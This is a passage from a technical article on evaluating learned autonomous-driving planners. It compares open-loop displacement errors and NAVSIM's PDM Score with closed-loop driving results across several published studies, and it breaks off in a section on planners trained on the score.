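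The 8-second rule is rough because it would also count a car that failed to detect a green light. Codevilla and colleagues therefore targeted the suspected cause by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would depend less on the speed reading. The table gives the percentage of routes completed.

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, original | Familiar, with speed estimation | New town and weather, original | New, with speed estimation |
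|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The gain was large on the new town's empty streets but negligible in regular traffic there. These figures include every kind of failure, so they support the explanation only indirectly. Some cars still got stuck after the change.

The random seed used in training also affected how a model failed. Of two models with the same design and data but different seeds, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop and run out of time.

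### Several good manoeuvres, one recording

A recording shows what one driver did, and other choices may have been just as good. The route command specifies whether to turn left or right at a junction, but not which side of an obstacle to pass or whether to enter a gap in traffic.

Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide, empty road. Half of the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half pass 1.5 metres to its right. A planner that always passes 1.5 metres to the left has no error on half of the recordings and an error of 3 metres on the other half. A planner that drives straight into the box has an error of 1.5 metres on every recording. Both planners therefore have the same average error at the box. Training often minimises squared error, which favours the planner that hits the box, because its average squared error is 2.25 square metres and the other planner's is 4.5.

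Many newer planners avoid this averaging by producing several candidate paths or by sampling one from a learned distribution. In closed loop, the planner then has to choose the same side of the box each time it replans. If it picks the left side at one moment and the right side half a second later, the car may hit the box even though each plan would avoid it if followed.

It is unclear how much this mechanism contributes to actual failures. Most recorded driving offers little choice of manoeuvre, as the high share of straight driving in nuScenes suggests. The success of planners that can represent several manoeuvres isn't clear evidence that the mechanism matters. Roboticists usually adopt diffusion policies to represent several ways of doing a task, but Simchowitz and colleagues found that these policies reduced compounding error even when the expert had only one.

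### Other traffic, the controller and delay

A planner with no displacement error can still lose control. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replayed the human driver's own path in nuPlan's simulator as if a planner had produced it. On a standard set of scenes, the human path scored 96 out of 100 when the other traffic replayed its recorded motion, but 82 when the traffic was reactive. On the paper's own benchmark scenes from Germany and San Francisco, the human path caused no collisions in replayed traffic, but it caused at-fault collisions in about 22% of scenes in reactive traffic.

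The human driver was responding to what the other drivers did, so the same path can be wrong once those drivers behave differently. Some of the collisions are surely artefacts, because the simulated cars follow a simple formula and real drivers would have left more room. But the same problem occurs on a real road whenever the ego vehicle's behaviour changes what others do. If the ego vehicle hesitates at a junction, another driver may go first, and the recorded path then runs through the space where that driver's car is.

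A controller and a physical car also have to carry out the plan. A worn tyre, a crosswind or a poor vehicle model can make the car's path differ from the plan, and the car drifts further if the error persists. If each of 100 steps pushes the car 1 centimetre sideways in a random direction, the pushes mostly cancel and the car typically ends up about 10 centimetres off, but if they all go the same way, it ends up a metre off. In tests with disturbed steering, Canevaro and colleagues found that imitation-trained planners performed worse with errors that lasted over several steps. A controller can also hide a planner's faults, as Bench2Drive's default steering did for UniAD.

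Delay can also make a planner lose control. If the steering responds 0.2 seconds after the camera captures an image, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has moved 2 metres in that time. A planner correcting a drift therefore keeps steering back after the car has reached the centre of the lane, and the car overshoots. The more sharply the planner corrects, the less delay it can tolerate before the car starts to weave. Open-loop tests can't show this because the recording doesn't advance while the planner computes.

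### What an unfamiliar scene adds

None of these mechanisms requires a distribution shift in the scenery. The kart fell off the track it had trained on. Codevilla and colleagues' better model completed 97% of routes on the empty streets of its training town but only 42% in dense traffic there. Moving to a new town with new weather lowered its completion rate by 7 points on empty streets, a much smaller drop than dense traffic caused in the training town, but by 27 points in regular traffic.

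Errors compound more in a new scene because the planner makes more mistakes per step and corrects them less reliably, so each mistake lasts longer. These effects multiply in the formula *k* × *e* × *T*. If the error rate doubles and recovery takes three times as long, the product is six times as large. Disturbances from the controller also become harder to correct. For example, a crosswind of the same strength is harder to handle on an unfamiliar street because the planner has less relevant training.

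Misleading cues that hold in the training towns may fail in a new one. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their planner reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data. This does little harm among the usual cars but could be dangerous in front of an unusual one. Other drivers' customs and the set of acceptable manoeuvres can also change. Differences in how much harm errors do, by contrast, come mostly from geometry. A half-degree drift moves the car equally far sideways in any town, although a narrower street leaves less room for it.

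Reinforcement learning offers some evidence on which of these matters most. A planner trained this way drives in simulation and learns from rewards for the outcome, so its training regularly includes the results of its own mistakes. Canevaro and colleagues tested one such planner, CaRL, and its performance dropped much less than that of imitation-trained planners in new cities and under disturbed steering. The imitation planners had also trained on artificially perturbed positions, so off-course examples were evidently not enough. But CaRL's rewards closely match the benchmark's scoring rules, and it had trained in both replayed and reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues say they cannot yet separate the effect of the rewards from that of closed-loop training.

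## How well have displacement errors predicted driving quality?

Several teams have measured the displacement errors of driving systems on recordings and then let the same systems drive. Most found little or no relation between these errors and driving quality. Waymo found a close relation, but it compared only larger and smaller versions of a single model.

These studies usually report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that knowing one score hardly helps in guessing the other. Low errors and high driving scores are both good, so a useful error measure should have a correlation with driving quality close to −1.

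### Steering networks in CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from a camera image, the car's speed and a route command. The networks shared a basic design but differed in depth, training data, loss function and protection against overfitting, and each was tested at 11 stages of its training. The basic measure on recordings was the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. This is the counterpart of displacement error for a network that outputs controls. In closed loop, each network attempted 25 trips in CARLA, and the share it completed was its success rate. The expert program controlled the throttle and brake, so the results concern only steering.

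The main comparison used a town and weather absent from the training data, and only the half of the results with the lower offline errors. On the usual kind of recording, with one forward-facing camera and an undisturbed expert, the absolute correlation between squared error and success rate was 0.39, which means a linear relation accounts for about 15% of the variation in success. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included noise in the expert's steering, and to 0.77, or 59% of the variation, when they included side cameras turned 30° to the left and right. Steering noise pushes the car off course, and a side camera sees roughly what the front camera would see if the car were pointing the wrong way. Both changes therefore test the network in positions that a drifting car would reach.

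Changing the error measure also helped, even on the usual recordings. Absolute error, which gives large misses less weight than squared error does, had a correlation of 0.61. Sorting the steering angles into left, straight and right and counting the wrong answers gave 0.65. Counting how often the error exceeded a set fraction of the expert's steering angle gave 0.64. Codevilla and colleagues also summed errors over several steps, which gives more weight to a steady bias. To their surprise, this did no better than absolute error, perhaps because the sum still doesn't measure whether a network would correct its own drift.

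Developers mostly want to know which of a few versions drives best. Codevilla and colleagues tested this in 12 comparisons across two towns, each between versions that differed in one respect, such as depth or loss function. The version with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 comparisons, and the version that scored best on the relative measure did so in 10. Given the number of versions and the ties between them, picking at random would have been right about 5 times, so squared error was barely better than chance. The result for the relative measure is uncertain because some of the best drivers were ahead by only one trip in 25.

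The network with the lowest prediction error can be a worse driver on unfamiliar roads. In the new town, a network trained on undisturbed driving from one camera had the lowest squared error in its group of four (0.0066) but completed only one of 25 trips. A network trained with steering noise had a higher error (0.0077) and completed five. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A large but brief steering error barely changes an average over hours of recordings.

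No offline measure could have matched every measure of driving, because the driving measures did not match each other. The correlation between the share of the distance covered and the kilometres driven between infractions was only 0.44.

### Good forecasters that drive badly

On nuPlan, planners that forecast better tended to drive worse. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran planners on 1,118 recorded scenes, simulating each for 15 seconds. nuPlan's open-loop score combines position and heading errors over the next eight seconds, and it falls to zero for a scene if the error is too large. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe time to collision. A crash that is the planner's fault usually reduces it to zero. All scores run from 0 to 100 and higher is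 better, so here a useful open-loop score would correlate positively with the closed-loop score.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
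| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned later waypoints | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | None | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that also moves nuPlan's reactive traffic, had the worst open-loop score of all the planners but drove better than every purely learned one.

PDM-Open, a small network that Dauner and colleagues built as a baseline, had the best open-loop score of any planner even though it receives no information about other road users. Its inputs are the centre line of the route for the next 120 metres and the car's own motion over the past two seconds. In one scene shown in their paper, IDM stays safely on the road but has a large displacement error because it takes a different lane from the human driver. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane correctly, but when it drives the car, its errors build up and the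 car leaves the road.

PDM-Closed adds a search to IDM. It projects every other road user forward at its current speed and direction, then generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates four seconds of driving along each path, using the same controller and vehicle model as nuPlan, then scores the results for safety, progress, traffic rules and comfort and picks the best. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

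nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so PDM-Hybrid keeps those two seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a network to move the later waypoints towards where a human driver would be. This doubles the open-loop score from 42 to 84, while the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

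Among the other six planners, those with higher open-loop scores tended to drive worse. The rank correlation between open-loop score and reactive closed-loop score is −0.77, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. With only six planners, this mostly reflects the difference between rule-based and learned planners. But changes to a single planner also raised one score while lowering the other. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowered its reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54. Adding the car's past motion as an input to a version of PDM-Open that does not use the centre line raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 and lowered its reactive closed-loop score from 51 to 38.

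The eight-second horizon probably accounts for part of the conflict. Where a driver will be in eight seconds depends on choices such as which lane to take, and the controller never uses that part of the plan. Dauner and colleagues suggest scoring only about the first two seconds. PDM-Closed's score of 92 also calls for some caution, because the planner chooses its paths with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, knows the exact positions of other road users, and never changes lanes.

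### Different predictors for the same planner

Whereas the nuPlan comparison changed the whole planner, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) changed only the module that forecasts other road users. It compared eight predictors, from a rule that assumes all road users keep their current velocity to neural networks such as LaneGCN. It tested each one in 50 scenarios per experiment in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded streets based on CARLA. The experiments used two planners. RVO picks a speed that avoids the forecast paths, while DESPOT also allows for uncertainty and other drivers' reactions. The driving score averages safety (how rarely the car came within a metre of another road user), speed and smoothness.

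The predictors' ADE on recordings had no significant correlation with this score, even though the recordings came from the same simulator as the driving test. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to the "dynamics gap", the difference between the recorded situations and those that arise when the car acts on the predictions. Suppose a predictor wrongly predicts that a van will pull out of a side street. The planner slows the car, the van's driver sees a space and pulls out, and the predictor must then forecast a situation that its own output helped create. In a recording, the human driver kept going and the van waited, whatever the predictor's output.

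To test the explanation, the researchers also measured ADE on the forecasts that each predictor made while the car was driving. The paper reports how far each change moved the correlation between ADE and driving quality towards a perfect −1, and the coefficients given here are calculated from those figures. When ADE was measured on recordings, the correlation was about 0 with RVO and +0.65 with DESPOT, so less accurate predictors went with roughly equal driving quality with RVO and better driving with DESPOT. When ADE was measured during driving, the correlation was about −0.77 with RVO and −0.5 with DESPOT. Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT.

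Those percentages are rough estimates. With only eight predictors, a coefficient of −0.5 could easily be chance. The percentages also overlap with other explanations. Scoring several forecasts instead of one moved the RVO correlation by 0.70, almost as much as the dynamics gap did, and the listed contributions add up to more than the whole mismatch. The direction of the result is believable, but ADE measured while driving can't replace a driving test, because measuring it requires running that test.

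Computing time also affected driving quality, and tests on recorded data don't measure its effect. The constant-velocity rule takes about 1 millisecond, LaneGCN takes 24, and a method that looks up similar past trajectories takes 224. In real time, their driving scores with DESPOT were 0.753, 0.637 and 0.526. When the team slowed the simulation to give the planner 30 times as long, the scores were 0.761, 0.742 and 0.692. Most of LaneGCN's disadvantage therefore came from its slowness, though it still scored below the constant-velocity rule with the extra time.

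### Camera-based models on Bench2Drive

*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists open-loop errors and closed-loop Driving Scores for end-to-end models on Bench2Drive. The open-loop error is the average distance from the expert's path over two seconds, so the long horizon that complicates the nuPlan results doesn't apply here. DriveTransformer has the lowest error, 0.62 metres, and a Driving Score of 63.46. The paper's own model, also called iPad, has the highest Driving Score, 65.02, with an error of 0.97 metres. The larger version of UniAD has a smaller error than iPad, 0.73 metres, but scores only 45.81.

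Over the 11 entries with both numbers, the rank correlation between error and Driving Score is about −0.26. Most of that comes from AD-MLP, the network without cameras that did well on nuScenes. It has a very large error on these recordings, 3.64 metres, and completes none of the routes. Without AD-MLP the correlation is practically zero, so among models with errors between 0.6 and 2 metres, the error did not predict which drove better. Wang and colleagues found a similarly weak rank correlation, −0.36, among seven models, but most of these also appear in the *iPad* comparison, so the two results aren't independent.

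### One model at many sizes

The main opposing evidence comes from Waymo, where Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 versions of one model on 447,000 hours of human driving for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. The versions had from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, and the largest computing budget was more than a hundred times the smallest. The model works much like a language model, dividing future motion into small standard steps and predicting the next step for up to eight road users at once. Its training loss is low when it assigns the recorded steps a high probability.

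For each computing budget *C*, the team found the model size with the lowest loss. The best losses followed a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

Here *a* and *b* are fitted constants, *b* is negative, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. If *b* were −0.3, ten times the computing power would halve the part of the loss above *L*<sub>∞</sub>. Displacement errors also fell as computing power increased.

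The team then briefly fine-tuned models from the series to plan the ego vehicle's motion along a given route, and tested them in 30-second driving simulations where some of the traffic replayed its recorded motion and some reacted. Every tenth of a second, the model sampled 128 possible plans and chose one close to the rest, with an adjustment for progress. The team set that adjustment separately for each model so that all were about equally assertive.

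The number of failed scenes, *η*, fell along the same kind of curve, *η*(*C*) = *cC*<sup>*d*</sup> + *K*. Since both quantities depend on *C*, combining the two equations gives failures directly from the loss:

$$\eta = K + c\left(\frac{L - L_\infty}{a}\right)^{d/b}$$

Both exponents are negative, so *d*/*b* is positive and a lower loss always goes with fewer failures. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop results can be a good proxy for closed-loop ones, but they warn that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving results.

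The definition of failure weakens the conclusion more than the narrow range does. A scene counts as failed if the car causes a collision, makes much more progress than the human driver did, or makes much less. The two progress conditions measure how closely the car imitates a recorded drive, as does the training loss, so some of the agreement between loss and failures follows from the definition. A car can also fail for waiting safely at a junction where the human went ahead. A count of collisions alone would be stronger evidence.

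### No relation at all, or none across designs?

Waymo's result and the others can both be right. Take two invented designs, each trained at three sizes:

| Size | Design A: error (m) | Design A: failures per 100 drives | Design B: error (m) | Design B: failures per 100 drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 30 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 25 | 1.2 | 15 |
| Large | 0.6 | 20 | 1.0 | 10 |

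Within each design, failures fall as error falls, with a correlation of exactly 1, but across all six models the correlation is −0.2. Design B could be a planner that, like IDM, often takes a different lane from the human and stays in it safely, which increases its error without causing crashes. In Waymo's equations, each design has its own values of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and the two constants, so a loss that corresponds to few failures in one design may correspond to many in another.

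Baniodeh and colleagues give a similar explanation. Earlier studies compared models with different architectures, sizes and training objectives, any of which can affect driving and forecasting separately. But a shared architecture isn't enough to make forecasting accuracy predict driving quality. Codevilla and colleagues' networks shared a design, and the correlation was still only 0.39 on ordinary recordings. Changing IDM's acceleration limit moved its forecasting and driving scores in opposite directions. Waymo kept the inputs, training objective and plan selection method the same, and adjusted the models to be equally assertive, so that little besides scale could affect the result.

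Codevilla and colleagues came closest to a second test of scale when they compared networks trained on different amounts of data. As training data increased from 0.2 to 25 hours, squared error in the familiar town fell from 0.0086 to 0.0007 and the success rate rose from 44% to 76%. However, the network trained on 5 hours had a slightly lower error than the one trained on 25 hours but drove worse. In the later NoCrash study, more training data often didn't improve driving.

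The evidence suggests that displacement errors have some relation to driving quality, but they don't reliably rank planners that differ in design, inputs or training method, even when those planners share an architecture. A developer who trains a larger version of the same model on more of the same data has some reason to expect that a lower error will mean better driving. But choosing between two designs, or deciding whether to add an input such as the car's past motion, requires testing both versions in closed loop.

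## Can an open-loop score be built that does predict driving?

Closed-loop tests are slow, and planners that use cameras need a simulator that renders realistic images. Researchers have therefore tried new ways to score plans on recorded drives. NAVSIM, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues used for their open-loop test of turns, simulates what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds. Its scores agree with closed-loop results much better than displacement errors do, though the evidence is weaker than the published correlations suggest.

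### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The planner receives real camera and lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, takes this command from the lanes on the map, so unlike the nuScenes command, it doesn't reveal part of the human driver's path.

The planner outputs one four-second path and has no further part in the test. A controller and a simplified vehicle model then move the car along that path in an overhead simulation, in steps of 0.1 seconds, while the other road users replay their recorded motion. A program computes five subscores from the result:

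| Subscore | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 if the car hits a road user and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, as a fraction of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed achieves, up to 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
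| Comfort (C) | 0 if acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds a limit, otherwise 1 |

The PDM Score (PDMS) combines them:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a van has broken down 30 metres ahead in its lane. The human driver moves 3.5 metres across into the next lane and continues at the same speed. A plan that continues straight hits the van after three seconds, so NC is 0 and the whole score is 0.

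A second plan brakes evenly to a stop in 20 metres. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so suppose it stops behind the van after 25 metres, which makes the second plan's progress 20/25, or 0.8. If the plan passes the other checks, it scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. A third plan copies the human's lane change. It scores 1, or 7/12 (about 0.58) if it cuts in too closely to pass the time-to-collision check.

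Final displacement error would again rank the crash above the safe stop. The PDM Score ranks them correctly because the simulation includes the van.

The benchmark's result is the average score over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averaged subscores. For TransFuser, a model that combines cameras and lidar, that shortcut gives about 80 rather than the correct 84, because failures tend to occur together in the same scenes and the shortcut penalises them more than once.

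### Scenes that need more than the current speed

Changing the score would have helped little if most of the scenes were still easy. On the unfiltered recordings, a planner that holds its speed and heading scores 79, against 91 for the human drivers. *NAVSIM* removes every scene in which this simple planner scores above 80. It also removes scenes in which the human scores below 80, since a low human score often indicates a labelling error. On the roughly 12,000 test scenes that remain, the simple planner scores about 21 and the human 94.8.

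This filtering largely fixed the problem of planners scoring well without camera input. A small network that receives only the car's motion and the command scores 65.6, while the camera-based models in the original comparison score between 83.4 and 84.0. On nuScenes, similar networks had matched camera-based models.

The best planners have since caught up with the human drivers. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports a score of 95.5, which is higher than the human drivers' score but isn't evidence that the planner drives more safely. The human drivers have perfect subscores for collisions, road departures and time to collision, and lose almost all their points on progress, where they average 87.5. A planner can therefore only beat them by going further in four seconds.

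### What the extended score adds

The original formula has some obvious gaps. For example, it doesn't check traffic lights and has no separate penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of plans that matched on the scored properties but differed in direction. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, but the mean difference in PDM Score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

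The Extended PDM Score (EPDMS) adds multipliers for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), along with a subscore for keeping to the lane (LK). It replaces comfort with two subscores, history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC), the second of which penalises successive plans that are inconsistent with each other:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

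According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the direction multiplier is 1 for less than 2 metres of wrong-way travel, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres and 0 beyond that. If the braking plan in the van example passes everything except extended comfort, it scores (4 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0)/16, or about 0.81.

Before the subscores are combined, a human filter sets the planner's score to 1 on any check where the human driver scored 0 in the same scene. Without this rule, a planner that used the oncoming lane to pass the van could score 0 for doing what the human did. But the filter can also remove the penalty for a planner's mistake because the human made one too, as Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*.

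Published EPDMS figures aren't always comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports a second version of the score only so that readers can compare its results with those from older code. Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from reporting EPDMS on the original test scenes, because their full procedure has a second stage.

### Testing recovery with views rendered in advance

In the original NAVSIM, the planner always starts from a position that a human driver reached. Pseudo-simulation, which Cao and colleagues developed for NAVSIM v2, adds starting positions that a planner might have reached through its own errors.

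The first stage works like the original test, except that other cars brake for the ego vehicle. It produces a score and the ego vehicle's position after four seconds. For the second stage, the researchers rendered camera images in advance from positions around the point the human driver reached after those four seconds. These positions are 5 metres apart along the road and 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on either side. The images come from 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs to the recorded images and can then draw the scene from a new viewpoint.

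The planner makes a new four-second plan from each of these positions. Its score from a position counts for more if the position is close to where its first plan ended:

$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat{w}_i\,s_{2,i}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> is the first-stage score, *s*<sub>2,*i*</sub> is the score from starting position *i*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance from that position to the end of the first plan. The constant *σ*² is 0.1 square metres.

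Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.1 metres from one starting position and 0.4 metres from another, with all the others too far away to affect the score. The weights are about 0.68 and 0.32. If the planner scores 0.9 from the first position but 0 from the second because it leaves the road, its second-stage score is 0.68 × 0.9, or about 0.61, and its combined score is 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55. A planner that can't correct a 40-centimetre drift therefore loses points even if its first plan was good.

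Cao and colleagues checked whether the rendered images were causing the failures by testing Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of TransFuser trained entirely on real images. It scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, but 44.2 on the second-stage images. So most of the drop probably comes from the new positions, although the second-stage scenes also take place four seconds later and may be harder for other reasons.

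On the benchmark's hard test set, which has 450 real starting scenes and 5,462 rendered ones, the same model has a combined score of 25.1. In March 2026 the best camera-based entry, DrivoR, scored 54.5 and the privileged planner PDM-Closed scored 56.6. These scores are low partly because the formula multiplies the scores from the two stages.

### Agreement with nuPlan's closed-loop score

*NAVSIM* compared its PDM Score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 151 planners in 396 scenes. The PDM Score correlated with the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. The correlation rose when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, and when planners replanned twice a second instead of ten times. The increase with shorter drives is consistent with errors having less time to build up.

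Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 83 planners and eight-second drives. Displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score barely correlated with driving performance. A single-stage test with a reduced version of EPDMS correlated at 0.83, and the two-stage test at 0.89. The second stage therefore raised the share of variation explained (the squared correlation) from about 70% to 80%. The two-stage test needed about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop drive.

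These correlations probably overstate how well the scores would predict driving elsewhere. The PDM Score is a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two measure much the same things. Cao and colleagues also chose *σ*² and the rule for combining the stages partly by checking which options correlated best with the same closed-loop results.

The comparison also included only privileged planners, because nuPlan doesn't render camera images. The comparison supports testing from displaced positions, but it doesn't show that results on the rendered images predict how a camera-based planner drives.

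### Eight methods on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues made a more independent comparison. They collected published results for methods tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes with reactive traffic. The two benchmarks differ in their images, traffic and scoring formulas. Eight of the 15 methods had complete results. The bottom row of the table gives each column's rank correlation with the Driving Score. The table omits Comfort because all eight methods score at least 99.9 on it.

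| Method | PDMS | Collisions (NC) | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
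| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.83 | |

The PDM Score orders 25 of the 28 pairs of methods correctly. Two of the three errors involve SafeDrive, which is third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. In the third, DriveSuprim leads on NAVSIM, but SparseDriveV2 drives better.

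Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive is too cautious. It has the best subscores for collisions, road departures and time to collision, and they argue that in closed loop it loses points for driving slowly. Their own data make this doubtful, because their Driving Scores come from the version of Bench2Drive's rules that measures speed separately and doesn't deduct points for slow driving. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two methods that overtake it in the closed-loop ranking. It may still run out of time or get stuck on some routes, but the published scores don't show this.

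Reweighting the subscores couldn't fix these errors. SafeDrive beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on all four subscores in the table, and DriveSuprim beats SparseDriveV2 on all four. Any formula that rewards higher values on those subscores therefore ranks all three pairs in the wrong order. This explains why Wang and colleagues found no simple combination that beat 0.90. They matched it by multiplying only the subscores for collisions, drivable area and progress, and even by adding the drivable area and progress subscores.

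#### The displacement result

For comparison, Wang and colleagues looked at displacement error and Driving Score for seven methods. They print a rank correlation of −0.36, but the numbers in their own table give about −0.14. With *d* as the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* as the number of methods, the calculation is:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 64}{7\times 48} \approx -0.14$$

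Neither value is statistically significant. The sign is negative because of one method, TCP, which has both the largest error and the worst Driving Score. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, so methods with larger errors tended to drive better. The correction slightly strengthens the paper's conclusion that displacement error doesn't predict driving.

The −0.14 and 0.90 figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the displacement result uses Bench2Drive's stricter scoring rules and only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. The PDM Score ranks those three methods correctly and displacement error ranks them in reverse, but three is a very small sample.

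### How far to trust the 0.90

With eight methods, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98, so the data are good evidence of a positive relation but don't show how strong it is. Much of the correlation comes from the three weakest methods, which rank last on both benchmarks. A developer would most likely be choosing among the five methods with the highest PDM Scores, and the rank correlation for those five is only 0.60.

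The claim that progress predicts driving better than collisions do is weaker still. The intervals overlap heavily, at about 0.31 to 0.97 for progress and −0.37 to 0.88 for collisions. Collision subscores differ by less than two points across the eight methods, so there is little variation to correlate with driving. Progress also depends on more than speed. Zhu and colleagues point out that a plan gets no credit for progress if it leaves the road or causes a collision with a road user, so a method can raise its average progress by avoiding these failures more often. They found this in NoRD, a model whose reported progress rose after further training even though its plans became slower and shorter.

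The methods also differ in ways that could raise both scores. Some use a much larger image network than others, some have lidar, and their training data differ. A larger image network might help on both benchmarks even if the PDM Score measures nothing specific to closed-loop driving. Most of the Driving Scores come from single runs, and Wang and colleagues say repeated runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points.

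NAVSIM uses real images and Bench2Drive uses CARLA's graphics, so each benchmark needs its own training data. The correlation therefore suggests that a design tends to work well on one if it works well on the other. It doesn't show that a particular trained network's PDM Score predicts how that network will drive.

The 0.90 does not apply to the extended score, EPDMS, either. Only five methods in Wang and colleagues' collection have both an EPDMS and a Driving Score, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.40. Five methods are too few to show that EPDMS is worse, but this comparison gives no reason to assume it is better.

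A rank correlation also doesn't measure how well any of the planners drive. Gao and colleagues' four models did much better on NAVSIM's turn scenes than on turns in closed loop, so a score could rank them perfectly and still badly overstate how well they all drive. The size of an improvement may also differ between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *DriveMind* (2026) reports that one design change raised its PDM Score from 78.2 to 81.0 but brought a much larger improvement on Bench2Drive.

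### When planners train on the score

Developers increasingly use the PDM Score as a training reward, which can weaken its relation to driving. Zhu and colleagues compared planners trained by imitation with the same planners after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the PDM Score of one planner, the smaller version of ReCogDrive, from 86.3 to 90.5. But its plans kept less well to the correct direction of travel, and the changes in heading between waypoints became much more erratic. The controller smooths out much of this before the program computes the score. The planner's score on the two-stage test didn't improve.

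The researchers then let the planners drive for four seconds, replanning every half second, in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new images as the car moves. They ran 288 difficult scenes in two ways. In one, a controller and vehicle model followed each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as the plan specified.

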